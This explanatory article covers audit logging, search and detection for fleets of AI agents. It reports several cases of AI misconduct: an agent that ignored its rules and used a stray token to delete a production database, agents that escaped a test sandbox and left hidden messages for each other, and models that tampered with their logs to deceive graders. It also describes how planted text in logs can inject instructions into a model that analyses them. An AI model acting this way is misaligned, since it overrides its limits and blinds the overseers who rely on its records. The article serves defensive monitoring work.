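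One model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools. Language models, rather than people, marked where harm began in the split-up tasks. Pramod and colleagues also caution that good results on their benchmark don't show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who tries to evade it.

Even a complete sequence of tool calls may not reveal intent. *NEXUS* (2026) tested a monitor on 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks that often used the same tools, and showed it which tools were used but not the prompts. The monitor had a precision of 51% and a recall of 71%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.591, while flagging every task would have scored 0.667. The test is deliberately difficult, but a log of tool names alone would have the same weakness. Recording the target of each call helps, but in some cases an investigator needs the transcript.

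### What labels still do better

An agent can do harm with a single call, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a private key. Reviewers can recognise that harm without looking at other sessions, and a fleet-wide report the next morning comes too late to prevent it. A destructive label and a confirmation prompt are far more useful in these cases.

Labels are also useful as columns in an analysis of the fleet. To find sessions that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication, an analyst needs a label for each of the three. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a rule that blocks open-world tools in sessions that have already accessed private data. The rule uses both the tool's label and the session's history.

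Aggregates can hide the event that matters. In the customer-record example, the average session read 50 records. If one session had read 5,000 and the other 199 had read 25 each, the average would be almost the same. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that monitoring by averages creates false confidence, and it also uses variation between runs as a signal. A company should therefore look at the largest values and at rare combinations of fields as well as totals.

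Totals also make harmless bulk work look suspicious. The 10,000 reads could be a yearly check of customers' addresses. The `job_id`, `activated_by` and `reason` fields may explain them, but the stated reason may be false, so someone should confirm it with the person who activated the job. Azarafrooz's results suggest that language models can't yet be relied on to tell harmful work from harmless work on their own, since even the best of the three methods wrongly flagged 3 of the 14 harmless look-alikes.

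### What each level can decide

A check on one call can show whether a user's agent is allowed to take that action on that target at that moment. Only this check can reliably prevent a single irreversible action. A review of one session can show whether the steps together lead to a result the user wouldn't approve, and can stop the agent before the last step if the warning comes in time. An analysis of the fleet can show that a total, a shared destination or a gap is abnormal for the company. It usually can't show why, so its result should be used to start an investigation, not to justify punishment.

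This works only if one log covers the whole fleet. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups of 15, for general support, technical problems and accounts. A separate team monitors each group with its own system, so each team may see normal behaviour even when the three groups together show a problem.

An organisation may have full visibility into its own agents and still miss a pattern that they form with other organisations' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the population-scale monitoring gap. The framework recommends that participants agree to report incidents to each other. Without such an agreement, an organisation may learn of a spreading failure only when the failure reaches its own systems.

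## How can millions of agent actions be searched?

A log that covers a whole fleet soon grows too large for anyone to read. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters article from September. Suppose a company runs that many agents, each makes one tool call every ten seconds, and each call leaves one event of 1 KB. The rate and the size are assumptions. They give:

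```text
30,000 agents ÷ 10 seconds   =  3,000 events per second
3,000 × 86,400 seconds       =  259 million events per day
259 million × 1 KB           =  259 GB per day, before compression
```

At one event per second, a person would need more than eight years to read one day's log.

The assumed rate is probably too high. Anthropic reported more than a billion agent decisions in August, which is about 373 per second, or one per agent every 80 seconds. If each decision was one tool call, the assumed rate is about eight times the real one. But the assumed size is probably too low. The example record of the voided invoice takes up about 1.3 KB without spaces and line breaks, and a log needs two events per call to reveal unfinished calls. With these corrections, the total is roughly 80 GB a day. That excludes any agents elsewhere in the company, since Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*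 describes the platform only as Anthropic's most-used one.

Storing this much data is easy, since even 259 GB would fit on a laptop. Finding the right twenty events is harder, and many organisations don't plan for it. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) cites a 2025 SANS Institute survey of security operations centres, in which 42% of organisations put all their data into a SIEM with no plan to retrieve or analyse it.

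### From an incoming event to a searchable row

The program that receives events first checks that each one has the required fields in the right format. WorkOS rejects malformed events so that they don't enter the log unnoticed. But a rejected event may be the only record of an action, so it is safer to store such events separately and count them. A sudden rise in the count on the day a vendor updates its client would alert the company that the format has changed.

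The program then translates each vendor's field names into the company's own. WorkOS avoids some of this work by using the same event names for all four of its coding-agent plugins, with a prefix for each product, so one query can cover them all. Shared standards may also help. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced OpenTelemetry traces from its managed agents and developer kits in October, although traces don't replace audit events.

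Translating logs into standard fields needs constant maintenance. Google's security platform has roughly 1,000 active parsers, programs that each translate one source's log format. According to Luo and colleagues, Google releases more than 200 parser updates a month. They found 496 different message formats in their Linux audit data alone. If a query or parser misses a relevant format, the search returns fewer events without an error message.

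**Duplicates.** If a gateway's connection breaks before it receives confirmation of an event, it sends the event again, and the log may end up with two copies. The receiving program can discard the second because both have the same `event_id`. It shouldn't compare the `call_id`, because the start and finish events of a call share one. Keeping a day's 259 million event IDs in memory for this check takes about 4 GB, at 16 bytes each. If two events have the same `event_id` but different contents, someone should investigate, because one may be forged. If the log is tamper-evident, the company should remove duplicates only from the searchable copy.

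**Late events.** An engineer might close a laptop on Friday evening with two hours of events not yet sent to the log, and not open it again until Monday. A nightly search of the previous day's actions would miss those events. Each event therefore needs two times, one for the action and one for its arrival in the log. The nightly search can then cover everything that arrived since the last search, which would include the Friday events on Monday night.

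**Clock differences** can make a log show events in the wrong order. Suppose an agent runs on a laptop whose clock is three minutes fast. The agent reads a file at 10:00, which the laptop records as 10:03, and emails the file at 10:01 through a gateway whose clock is correct. The log shows the email before the read, so the agent would seem not to have sent that file.

To show how far off its clock is, the laptop can add its current time to each batch of events it sends. If a batch marked 10:03:00 arrives at 10:00:01 by the central log's clock, the laptop is about three minutes fast. The company should store the corrected time beside the original, because the correction is an estimate. Network delays make it too imprecise to order events less than a second or so apart. Within a session, the client can number its events to record their order. Across machines, cause and effect often determine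 the order, since a reply can't come before its request and a sub-agent can't start before its parent.

### Columns, partitions and indexes

Databases for everyday business usually store each row together, which suits a program that opens one invoice at a time, while databases for analysis often store each column together. To count the day's calls to each tool, a row-based database without a suitable index has to read all 259 GB. A column-based one reads only the tool names, which take up about 520 MB if each name is replaced with a two-byte number.

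Columns with few different values, such as the outcome, also compress well, but random identifiers and hashes barely compress. Column storage is slower for looking up single events than for counting millions, because showing one complete event requires collecting values from dozens of places.

Partitioning divides the table by time, for example into one part per day. If the company keeps named events for 13 months, as in the retention schedule suggested earlier, the log grows to about 102 TB, but a search for one Saturday has to open only that Saturday's partition. The company can also delete a whole expired day at once by dropping its partition. Late events belong in the partition for the day of the action, so a partition may not be complete until days after that day ends.

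An index lists each value of a field with the locations of the events that contain it. An index on the session is especially useful because one session may have only a few hundred of the day's 259 million events. An index on the user is useful for the same reason, at least for people with few agents. An index on the tool quickly finds three calls to a rarely used export function. But if a tenth of all calls read files, the index saves little time in finding them, and the database may as well scan the whole column.

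Ben Naim recommends indexing the logs by trace or correlation identifier for analysts who investigate incidents, by event type and time for software that learns normal behaviour, and by identity and resource for auditors. Every index takes up space and adds work to each of the 3,000 writes per second, so a company should add only the indexes its staff will use.

### Why free text and nested arguments are slow to search

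Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation for an agent that handles faults in cloud systems, shows how nesting complicates a search. The agent's log puts the tool's name and arguments inside a general field called `customDimensions`. An analyst has to extract the name with `tostring(customDimensions.ToolName)` before filtering by it. The arguments are also stored as JSON within that field, so searching for a resource means unpacking two layers. Without an index on the nested value, the database has to unpack every event in the chosen period.

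Free text is harder still to search, because programs describe the same event in different words. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a failed login may appear as "Failed password for root" in one message and "authentication failure; user=root" in another. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* notes that free-text logs need regular expressions (patterns that match text) even for simple questions, whereas named fields can be queried directly. An ordinary index can't find a file name in the middle of a long command, because it sorts commands by how they begin. A full-text index lists separate words, but it may split `INV-20418` at the hyphen.

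The best remedy is to copy frequently searched values into their own columns when the event arrives. The `target` field in the example record does this for the invoice number. The full arguments can stay in the restricted store, where investigators open them only for the few events they have already found.

### What sampling saves and what it loses

Keeping one event in a hundred would reduce 259 GB a day to 2.6 GB and still give accurate estimates of common activity. If a tool accounts for 10% of calls, its share of the sample would usually be within 0.04 percentage points of that.

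For an audit record, however, the loss is severe. A tool that agents used five times in a day has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a 1% sample. If an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, the sample keeps both events only once in 10,000 cases. Sampling whole sessions keeps such sequences together but still discards 99 sessions out of 100. Investigators can't conclude anything from a missing event, since the action may never have happened or may have fallen outside the sample.

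Some companies log only errors. AWS warns that leaving out successful operations makes it harder to reconstruct the full sequence. An error-only log would omit all of the weekend's successful invoice voids.

Charts of fleet activity can use samples, as long as the log itself keeps every event. A company that needs to save space can merge repeated reads. If an agent checks the same file 600 times in an hour and does nothing else in between, a single event with a count and the first and last times preserves most of the evidence.

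### Four searches on a small table

The four searches below are written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They use a fictitious table called `events`, in which every call succeeded. The last column contains a label that the company assigns to each event when it arrives.

| event_time | session_id | user_id | client_id | tool | target | label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-09-28 09:00 | ses-1 | u-2093 | chat | get_customer | customer:88 | sensitive_read |
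| 2026-09-28 09:04 | ses-1 | u-2093 | chat | list_invoices | customer:88 | read |
| 2026-09-30 14:10 | ses-2 | u-3110 | editor | send_email | sales@example.net | outbound_send |
| 2026-10-05 10:02 | ses-3 | u-2093 | chat | get_customer | customer:412 | sensitive_read |
| 2026-10-05 10:05 | ses-3 | u-2093 | chat | send_email | sales@example.net | outbound_send |
| 2026-10-06 02:00 | ses-4 | u-2093 | job-runner | get_customer | customer:412 | sensitive_read |
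| 2026-10-06 11:00 | ses-5 | u-3110 | chat | send_email | sales@example.net | outbound_send |
| 2026-10-06 11:04 | ses-5 | u-3110 | chat | get_customer | customer:412 | sensitive_read |
| 2026-10-07 16:20 | ses-6 | u-4057 | editor | upload_file | files.example.org | outbound_send |

**Everything done for one user through one client**

```sql
SELECT event_time, session_id, tool, target
FROM events
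WHERE user_id = 'u-2093'
  AND client_id = 'chat'
  AND event_time >= '2026-09-01'
ORDER BY event_time;
```

`SELECT` lists the columns to show and `WHERE` sets the conditions. The date lets the database skip older partitions. The query returns four events and leaves out the one from 6 October at 02:00, which came through the job runner.

This works only if `user_id` always identifies the person. Datadog's original events may identify the person in either of two fields, so the analyst has to join two conditions with `OR` and put parentheses around them. Without the parentheses, the client condition would apply only to the second field, because SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, and the result would include the person's own actions through every client.

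**Tools used for the first time this week**

```sql
SELECT tool, MIN(event_time) AS first_used
FROM events
GROUP BY tool
HAVING MIN(event_time) >= '2026-10-05';
```

The query groups the events by tool, finds the earliest event in each group, and keeps the tools whose earliest event falls in the week starting Monday 5 October. Only `upload_file` qualifies. A real query should group by server as well.

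A query for tools first used this week has to search the whole history. If the date were under `WHERE`, the query would ignore everything before Monday, and every tool used this week would look new. Searching the whole history is slow on a large log, so a company can instead keep a small table of every tool and its first use, and update it as events arrive. The company should keep this table longer than the events, or a tool last used 14 months ago will look new when an agent uses it again.

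**A sensitive read followed by an outbound send in the same session**

```sql
SELECT r.session_id, r.target AS what_it_read, s.target AS sent_to
FROM events AS r
JOIN events AS s
  ON s.session_id = r.session_id
 AND s.event_time > r.event_time
WHERE r.label = 'sensitive_read'
  AND s.label = 'outbound_send';
```

This query uses the table twice, once for reads (`r`) and once for sends (`s`). It pairs events from the same session if the send came later. The result is:

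| session_id | what_it_read | sent_to |
|---|---|---|
| ses-3 | customer:412 | sales@example.net |

In session `ses-5`, the agent used the same two tools but sent its email four minutes before it read the record, so the query leaves that session out. The result shows that the agent in `ses-3` had an opportunity to leak the customer's data, but not whether the email contained any of it.

If a session has 100 sensitive reads followed by 20 sends, the query returns 2,000 rows, so a practical version would show each session once. Where the client supplies event numbers, it should also compare those instead of times. The query can't find data that one session saves to a file and another sends out.

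**One resource touched by unusually many sessions**

```sql
SELECT target, COUNT(DISTINCT session_id) AS sessions
FROM events
WHERE event_time >= '2026-10-05'
GROUP BY target
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT session_id) >= 3
ORDER BY sessions DESC;
```

`DISTINCT` counts each session once, however often it used the resource. The query returns `customer:412`, which three sessions read that week. Three is an arbitrary threshold for a small table. On a real log, thousands of sessions might open a shared price list every day, while only two might open a typical customer record. The company should therefore compare each resource's session count with its own past counts or with those of similar resources.

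Counting distinct sessions exactly takes a lot of memory because the database has to keep a record of which sessions it has already counted. Many databases can instead estimate the count, typically to within 1% or 2%, using only a few kilobytes per resource. That is accurate enough to choose which resources to count exactly.

This query would miss the 200 sessions described earlier, since no two of them read the same customer record. Finding them requires counting the different targets per tool. AWS recommends saving query templates so that investigators don't have to write queries from scratch, and a collection that covers both patterns is more useful than any single query. A company can also run these queries on a schedule and raise an alarm when one returns a result.

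### Which agent started which

In the example record, the agent that prepared the month-end accounts started the sub-agent that voided the invoice. A join like the one in the third query can find an agent's direct sub-agents, and a second join can find the sub-agents they started. But an investigator doesn't know in advance how many levels there are. If every agent starts five others, the first agent and the three levels below it make up 156 sessions.

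A recursive query repeats the same step until it finds no more sessions. This one uses a table called `sessions`, with one row per session and the identifier of its parent:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE family AS (
  SELECT session_id, 0 AS depth
  FROM sessions
  WHERE session_id = 'ses-7e91'
  UNION ALL
  SELECT s.session_id, f.depth + 1
  FROM sessions AS s
  JOIN family AS f ON s.parent_session_id = f.session_id
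  WHERE f.depth < 20
)
SELECT session_id, depth FROM family;
```

The first part finds the month-end session. The second part repeatedly adds every session whose parent is already in `family`. The limit of 20 levels prevents an endless search if false or faulty data makes two sessions each other's parent. The investigator can then look up the events of every session in the result.

If a sub-agent's session record never reached the table, the query stops there and misses every agent further down that branch. A separate search for sessions whose parent isn't in the table finds these gaps.

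As a shortcut, an investigator can search the `chain` field in the example record for every event that includes `agent-month-end`. The field lists agents rather than sessions, so it can't distinguish September's run from October's. Microsoft's log records each step's identifier and its parent's, which preserves the hierarchy within one request. But a job that an agent schedules for the next day may begin a new trace, and the company then needs its own link between the two traces.

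Investigators may also have to trace individual actions. Ben Naim argues that analysts need to query events as a graph, with links between related events, instead of as a flat list. In his schema, a data-access event links to the event that triggered it, a policy decision links to the event it applied to, and an error links to the event that caused it. An investigator can follow these links from a leaked file back to the tool call that opened it.

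A graph database stores such links directly, so it can follow them without repeatedly searching a table. For a family of a few hundred sessions, a recursive query with an index on `parent_session_id` is usually fast enough. A graph database is more useful when an investigation has to follow several kinds of link, for example from an agent to a file, then to another agent, then to a credential.

### Questions in ordinary language

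Many people who need the log can't write SQL. In WorkOS's console, a user can ask who deleted a file, and a language model queries the log and answers with references to the events it found. The plugin for Claude Code also lets the coding agent search the log. How much to trust the answers depends on how often the model writes the right query.

*Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on translating 230 questions about security data into KQL, Microsoft's query language for logs. In the best setup, a small model wrote a draft query and a larger one corrected it using the database's list of tables and columns.

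| Test | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| The query follows the rules of the language | 0.987 |
| Every column exists in the tables that the query uses | 0.906 |
| The query reads the same tables as the reference answer | 0.659 |
| It filters by the same columns | 0.537 |
| It filters for the same values | 0.562 |

A model can therefore write a query that runs without errors but answers a different question. In one example, the larger model repaired a draft that broke the rules of the language, but the query still filtered by the wrong column. Muzammil and colleagues warn that such a query can return no rows and no error, so an analyst may overlook a real threat.

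The last three scores probably understate accuracy, because a correct query can differ from the reference answer. For example, GPT-5's score for tables fell from 0.70 to 0.28 when the researchers gave it more information about the database, partly because the test penalises any extra table. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Luo and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, with a system called Sieve. Sieve collects examples of the message formats in a log and gives them to the model with the analyst's question. The model writes a short program, which searches the complete log in an isolated process with no network access. On complex questions, such as finding users who logged in from two addresses within a minute, Sieve's average error rate was 0.10, compared with 0.34 for handwritten scripts. On simple filters, the two did about equally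 well.

The handwritten scripts were deliberately basic, like the code an analyst might write in under ten minutes, so the comparison doesn't show that Sieve outperforms a careful expert. The 133 questions were also about ordinary system logs, such as login records, not agents' tool calls. Even so, the approach could help when an investigation involves a vendor whose log format the company has never translated.

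General tests of models that write SQL are a poor guide to performance on an audit log. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) notes that the three best-known benchmarks measure different skills. Spider tests whether a model can combine SQL operations, BIRD uses larger and more realistic databases, and Spider 2.0 requires several steps on commercial database systems. Many of the reference answers are also wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples it checked and 62.8% of those from a version of Spider 2.0. One reference answer had swapped latitude and longitude. Correcting a sample of 100 BIRD questions raised one system's accuracy from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place to first.

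A company should therefore write a test of perhaps 50 questions about its own log, with answers that its analysts have checked. The console should also show the query and the matching events with every answer. Suppose a manager asks whether any agent sent data outside the company this week, and the model searches only for `send_email`. In the table above, that query returns two emails but misses the upload on 7 October. The written answer might look complete, but someone who reads the query can see that it covers only one tool.

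An answer of "no events found" needs the most care because it gives the reader no events to check it against. The console should at least show the period it searched and how many events that period contains. For common questions, it is safer to use a reviewed query template in which the model fills in only the user, client and dates.

The model should search with the access rights of the person who asks. If it has full access to the log, an employee who is allowed to see only their own agents' events could use it to read a colleague's events, which is the confused deputy problem again. A read-only account prevents a faulty query from changing the log, and a time limit prevents it from blocking the database for everyone else.

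### Instructions hidden in events

A model that reads the events, rather than only writing the query, is also exposed to prompt injection. Attackers can influence much of the text in a security log, including file names, email subjects and error messages. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes how a model asked to analyse such a log may treat that text as an instruction. In *LogJack* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B carried out commands planted in cloud logs in 86% of the trials in which it could act. It is an older model, so the figure doesn't apply to current models in general.

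An attacker could plant text in an audit log to influence a model that later investigates the attack. The model might omit the attacker's events from its summary or describe them as harmless. If it could also send messages or change settings, it might do further damage.

The simplest protection is to keep events away from the model. The model needs only the question and the column names to write a query, and the database can run it and show the results directly to the user. Sieve lacks part of this protection because its prompts include sample lines from the log. Running the program in an isolated process limits the damage it could do, but text planted in the log might still influence which events the program looks for.

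A summary is sometimes worth the risk, such as when a query returns 3,000 events. WorkOS's console treats the body of every event as untrusted data. Telling the summarizing model to ignore instructions in the events may help but isn't reliable, so it should have no tools except read-only search. The console can show totals from the database beside the summary. If the database counts 40 deletions and the summary describes only 39, the investigator can open the full list to find the missing one.

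## How do audit logs help detect and stop harmful agent activity?

A scheduled search may raise an alarm too late to help if the harm happens quickly. Companies use records of agent activity at three points in time.

| Use | Time available | What the log contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a call before it runs | Milliseconds, or minutes if a person has to approve it | Past events for testing the rule, and a record of each refusal |
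| Alerting someone while the agent is still working | Minutes to hours | New events as they arrive |
| Investigating afterwards | Days to years | The full history |

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an unrelated access token for PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, and used it to delete a storage volume. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the latest backups, which were on the same volume. Railway later recovered the data, as Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog.

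No alert could have prevented this deletion. The delay between a harmful action and an effective response has five parts:

```text
delay = recording + delivery + detection + decision + revocation
```

The table adds up these times for two setups. In the slow one, the delivery time is the half-hour interval at which GitLab's dashboard collects Cursor sessions, and the decision time is OpenAI's current limit for its responders. The other values are assumptions.

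| Step | Slow setup | Fast setup |
|---|---|---|
| The client records the event | 1 second | 1 second |
| The event reaches the central log | Up to 30 minutes | 10 seconds |
| A search finds it | Up to 5 minutes | 1 second |
| A person decides what to do | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Someone revokes the agent's access | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| **Total** | **Up to 70 minutes** | **About 5 minutes** |

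Even the fast setup takes about 36 times as long as the deletion, mostly because a person has to decide whether to revoke the agent's access. If software revoked it automatically, the total would fall to 22 seconds, which is still too slow to prevent the deletion.

An alert is useful if it arrives in time for someone to act before the damage becomes permanent, and a company can often delay that point more easily than it can speed up the alert. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions through its API were immediate and final. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for both. With the slow setup, a customer would now have almost 47 hours left to restore the volume after responding to the alert, provided the agent's token doesn't also let it make a deletion final.

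Some harm also builds up slowly enough for an alert to limit it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. A response within ten minutes would have shortened the exposure by more than 90%.

### Should companies constrain agents instead?

Srikumar and Nguyen consider it reasonable to object that companies should limit what agents can do instead of monitoring them. The PocketOS case supports this objection. A token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion, however slow the log was. Written instructions don't provide the same protection. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, and the agent broke them.

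Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints assume people can predict failures, so monitoring is for the ones they can't. Railway had planned for mistaken deletions in its dashboard, but not for an agent finding an old token and bypassing the dashboard. OpenAI had a similar experience in July 2026 while testing its models' hacking skills in an environment without direct internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

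This reply is only partly convincing, because somebody also has to design the detectors. A rule that looks for deleted databases won't find leaked customer records. But a log of every action lets people search later for patterns the rule writers didn't anticipate. Constraints therefore protect better against a known action that can't be undone, while monitoring is more useful against harm that builds up or that nobody foresaw.

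The log also shows how well the constraints work. Docker (2026), which sells software for running agents in isolated environments, records whether its policy allowed an action, denied it or held it for a person to review. An agent's transcript often includes the refused request and the resulting error, so Docker slightly overstates its case when it argues that only the program that enforces a policy can record denied and held actions.

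Past events also help a company set limits. Before blocking sessions that void more than 20 invoices, it can test the rule on last month's log. If the rule would have stopped 300 legitimate sessions, the limit is too low.

When a fixed limit is too crude, another model can review the call before it runs. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and can block them or have the user confirm them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested in preliminary experiments. The company chose those sessions after the incident, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often the reviewer would interrupt ordinary work.

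### Detection by fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alarm when events meet a condition written in advance. For the billing agents, the condition might be that one session voids more than 20 invoices within ten minutes. The rule has to check events when they arrive, because a search for actions in the last ten minutes will miss any that reach the log half an hour late.

Elastic published a list of its detection rules that match stages of the Hugging Face attack. One of them raises an alarm when someone reads many different secrets in a Kubernetes cluster in quick succession. Such rules run quickly and take little compute, and an analyst can see exactly why one raised an alarm. However, an agent can stay under a rule's threshold, deliberately or by chance.

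Elastic advises companies to write rules about outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials, and to keep them on even for approved agents. The PocketOS agent, for example, was an approved tool doing approved work until it used the token, so a rule that exempted coding agents would have missed its use of the token.

### Detection by comparison with a baseline

A baseline describes what is normal for an agent, user or credential, and the detector looks for activity that departs from it. If the agent that finds duplicate invoices has voided between two and nine at the end of each month for a year, voiding 40 in one night should raise an alarm, even if the voids are spread over several hours and never break the rule above.

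The simplest baseline is a list of past activity. Elastic has a rule that detects when a long-term access key is used from a new network address, and another that detects the first use of an Amazon command that reveals which account a credential belongs to. Someone who has just found an unfamiliar key might well run that command first.

New agents have no history from which to build a baseline, and a legitimate update can suddenly change an old agent's behaviour. A baseline can also include harmful behaviour. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other on the package server in May, two months before the break-in, so a baseline built from June's events would have included those messages as normal activity.

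Some signs of an automated attacker are less useful in a log of agent activity, because a company's own agents may also repeat themselves and make odd mistakes. Elastic lists rerunning commands that already succeeded and issuing malformed commands after a skilled attack. These signs can help distinguish an agent from a human intruder, but Elastic recommends using them as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking an action.

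### Detection by a language model

A language model can judge whether a group of events makes sense together. For example, it might be given a scheduled job's stated purpose, "Month-end clean-up", and a list of the job's actions. If the job read customer records and uploaded a file to an outside address, the model could flag that the upload doesn't fit the purpose, even if nobody had written a rule about such uploads.

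According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the July intrusion by using a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data. The connection between several signals revealed the attack. This is good evidence that the method can work on a real attack, but one success doesn't show how many other attacks it would miss. Elastic sells a similar feature that combines scattered alerts into one account of an attack, but it demonstrated the feature on mock data based on public reports, which is weaker evidence.

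Models cost more to run than rules, and the agents under review may write text that misleads the reviewing model. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident sometimes tried to deceive the software that graded their work, for example by tampering with their message logs or printing misleading output. None of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A company should keep the reviewer's copy of the log where agents can't write to it.

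### What requires the transcript

An audit event for the PocketOS deletion would have shown a valid token and a successful call. The transcript would also show that the agent was supposed to fix a problem in the test environment and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Docker's records contain no prompts, agent output or parameter values, so a reviewer with only those records can't tell an agent that obeyed its user from one that didn't.

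The agent's reasoning can help distinguish a misunderstanding from an attempt to get around a restriction, and it is better evidence if the agent wrote it before acting. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying. Crane called this a confession, but the agent wrote it afterward in response to the question, so it may not describe what led to the deletion.

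*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that context improves detection. It describes classifiers that protect Anthropic's models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, in this case about weapons. In one comparison, an older system judged prompts and replies separately, while a newer one read each reply together with its prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the newer one in 226,000. That is roughly half the rate, though the estimate is uncertain because testers found only two weaknesses in the newer system. The newer system also cost 50% more to run.

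During an incident, responders must be able to open the transcripts of suspicious sessions within minutes. If opening the restricted store requires a second person's approval, that person has to be on call at night too, or the company needs an emergency procedure whose use it reviews afterwards.

### Why most alarms are false

Consider a fleet that makes one million tool calls a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

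```text
real alarms    =     100 × 0.90   =    90
false alarms   = 999,900 × 0.001  ≈ 1,000
share real     = 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%
```

About eleven of every twelve alarms are false, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless calls, because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones 10,000 to 1. If only ten calls a day were harmful, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real in the original example, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.009% of harmless calls.

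Elastic advertises that agents cut its own security team's triage time from 30 minutes per alert to under 3. At 30 minutes each, 1,090 alarms a day would take 545 hours, or about 68 people working eight-hour shifts. At 3 minutes each, they would still take about seven people.

The number of alarms also affects how well people review them. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, that many are false and that critical ones routinely go unnoticed. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among these analysts. Reviewing agents can be harder than reviewing network alerts, because the reviewer may need to know the business. In their example, a bank uses an agent to check new clients, and someone has to decide whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory.

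Grouping alarms by session reduces an analyst's work. If one misconfigured job causes 400 of the false alarms, the analyst can dismiss them together. The remaining alarms need a second check before they reach a person.

### Cheap checks on everything, costly review of a few

Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers show how much a second check can save. The first generation increased computing costs by 23.7%, while the latest adds roughly 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In the newer design, a cheap check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive one. The average cost per exchange is:

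```text
cost = c1 + p × c2
```

Here *c1* is the compute used by the small classifier, *c2* is the compute used by the main one, and *p* is the share of traffic that goes through both. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a small classifier that used a third as much compute as the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for more than three quarters of that because it runs on all traffic.

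They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the protected model already produces as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra compute and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, so the average fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

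The savings didn't noticeably weaken the protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of all the systems in the study. The 1% figure applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller model.

The check that uses more compute examines only what the lighter first check flags, so the first check should flag generously. A false flag uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, because it leads only to a closer look.

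Most companies can't attach a probe to a vendor's model, but they can apply the same principle to an audit log. Rules and baselines check every event, a language model reads the flagged sessions, and people see what is left. In the earlier example, suppose the model keeps 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones:

| Stage | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
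| After rules and baselines | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| After the language model | 81 | 50 | 62% |

People now have 131 alarms to review instead of 1,090. At 30 minutes each, that takes eight people instead of 68. But the second stage misses nine more attacks, in addition to the ten that the first stage missed. The company might accept the extra misses for unusual file reads but send every alarm about a large payment straight to a person.

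Random checks are a poor way to find out how much the detectors miss because, like sampled logs, they are likely to miss rare events. A sample of 1,000 calls that raised no alarm would have about a 1% chance of including one of the ten harmful ones. It is more informative to have a test agent perform harmless imitations of harmful actions and count how many raise an alarm. OpenAI is adding automated tests of this kind to its research systems.

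### How quickly companies respond

OpenAI's monitors read agents' available reasoning as well as their actions. Since the July incident, the company has published unusually specific targets for responding to alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

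Pausing agents unless someone can rule out a problem is sensible when alarms are serious and rare. With 1,090 alarms a day, or one every 80 seconds, that rule would keep much of the fleet paused, so it depends on earlier stages removing most false alarms.

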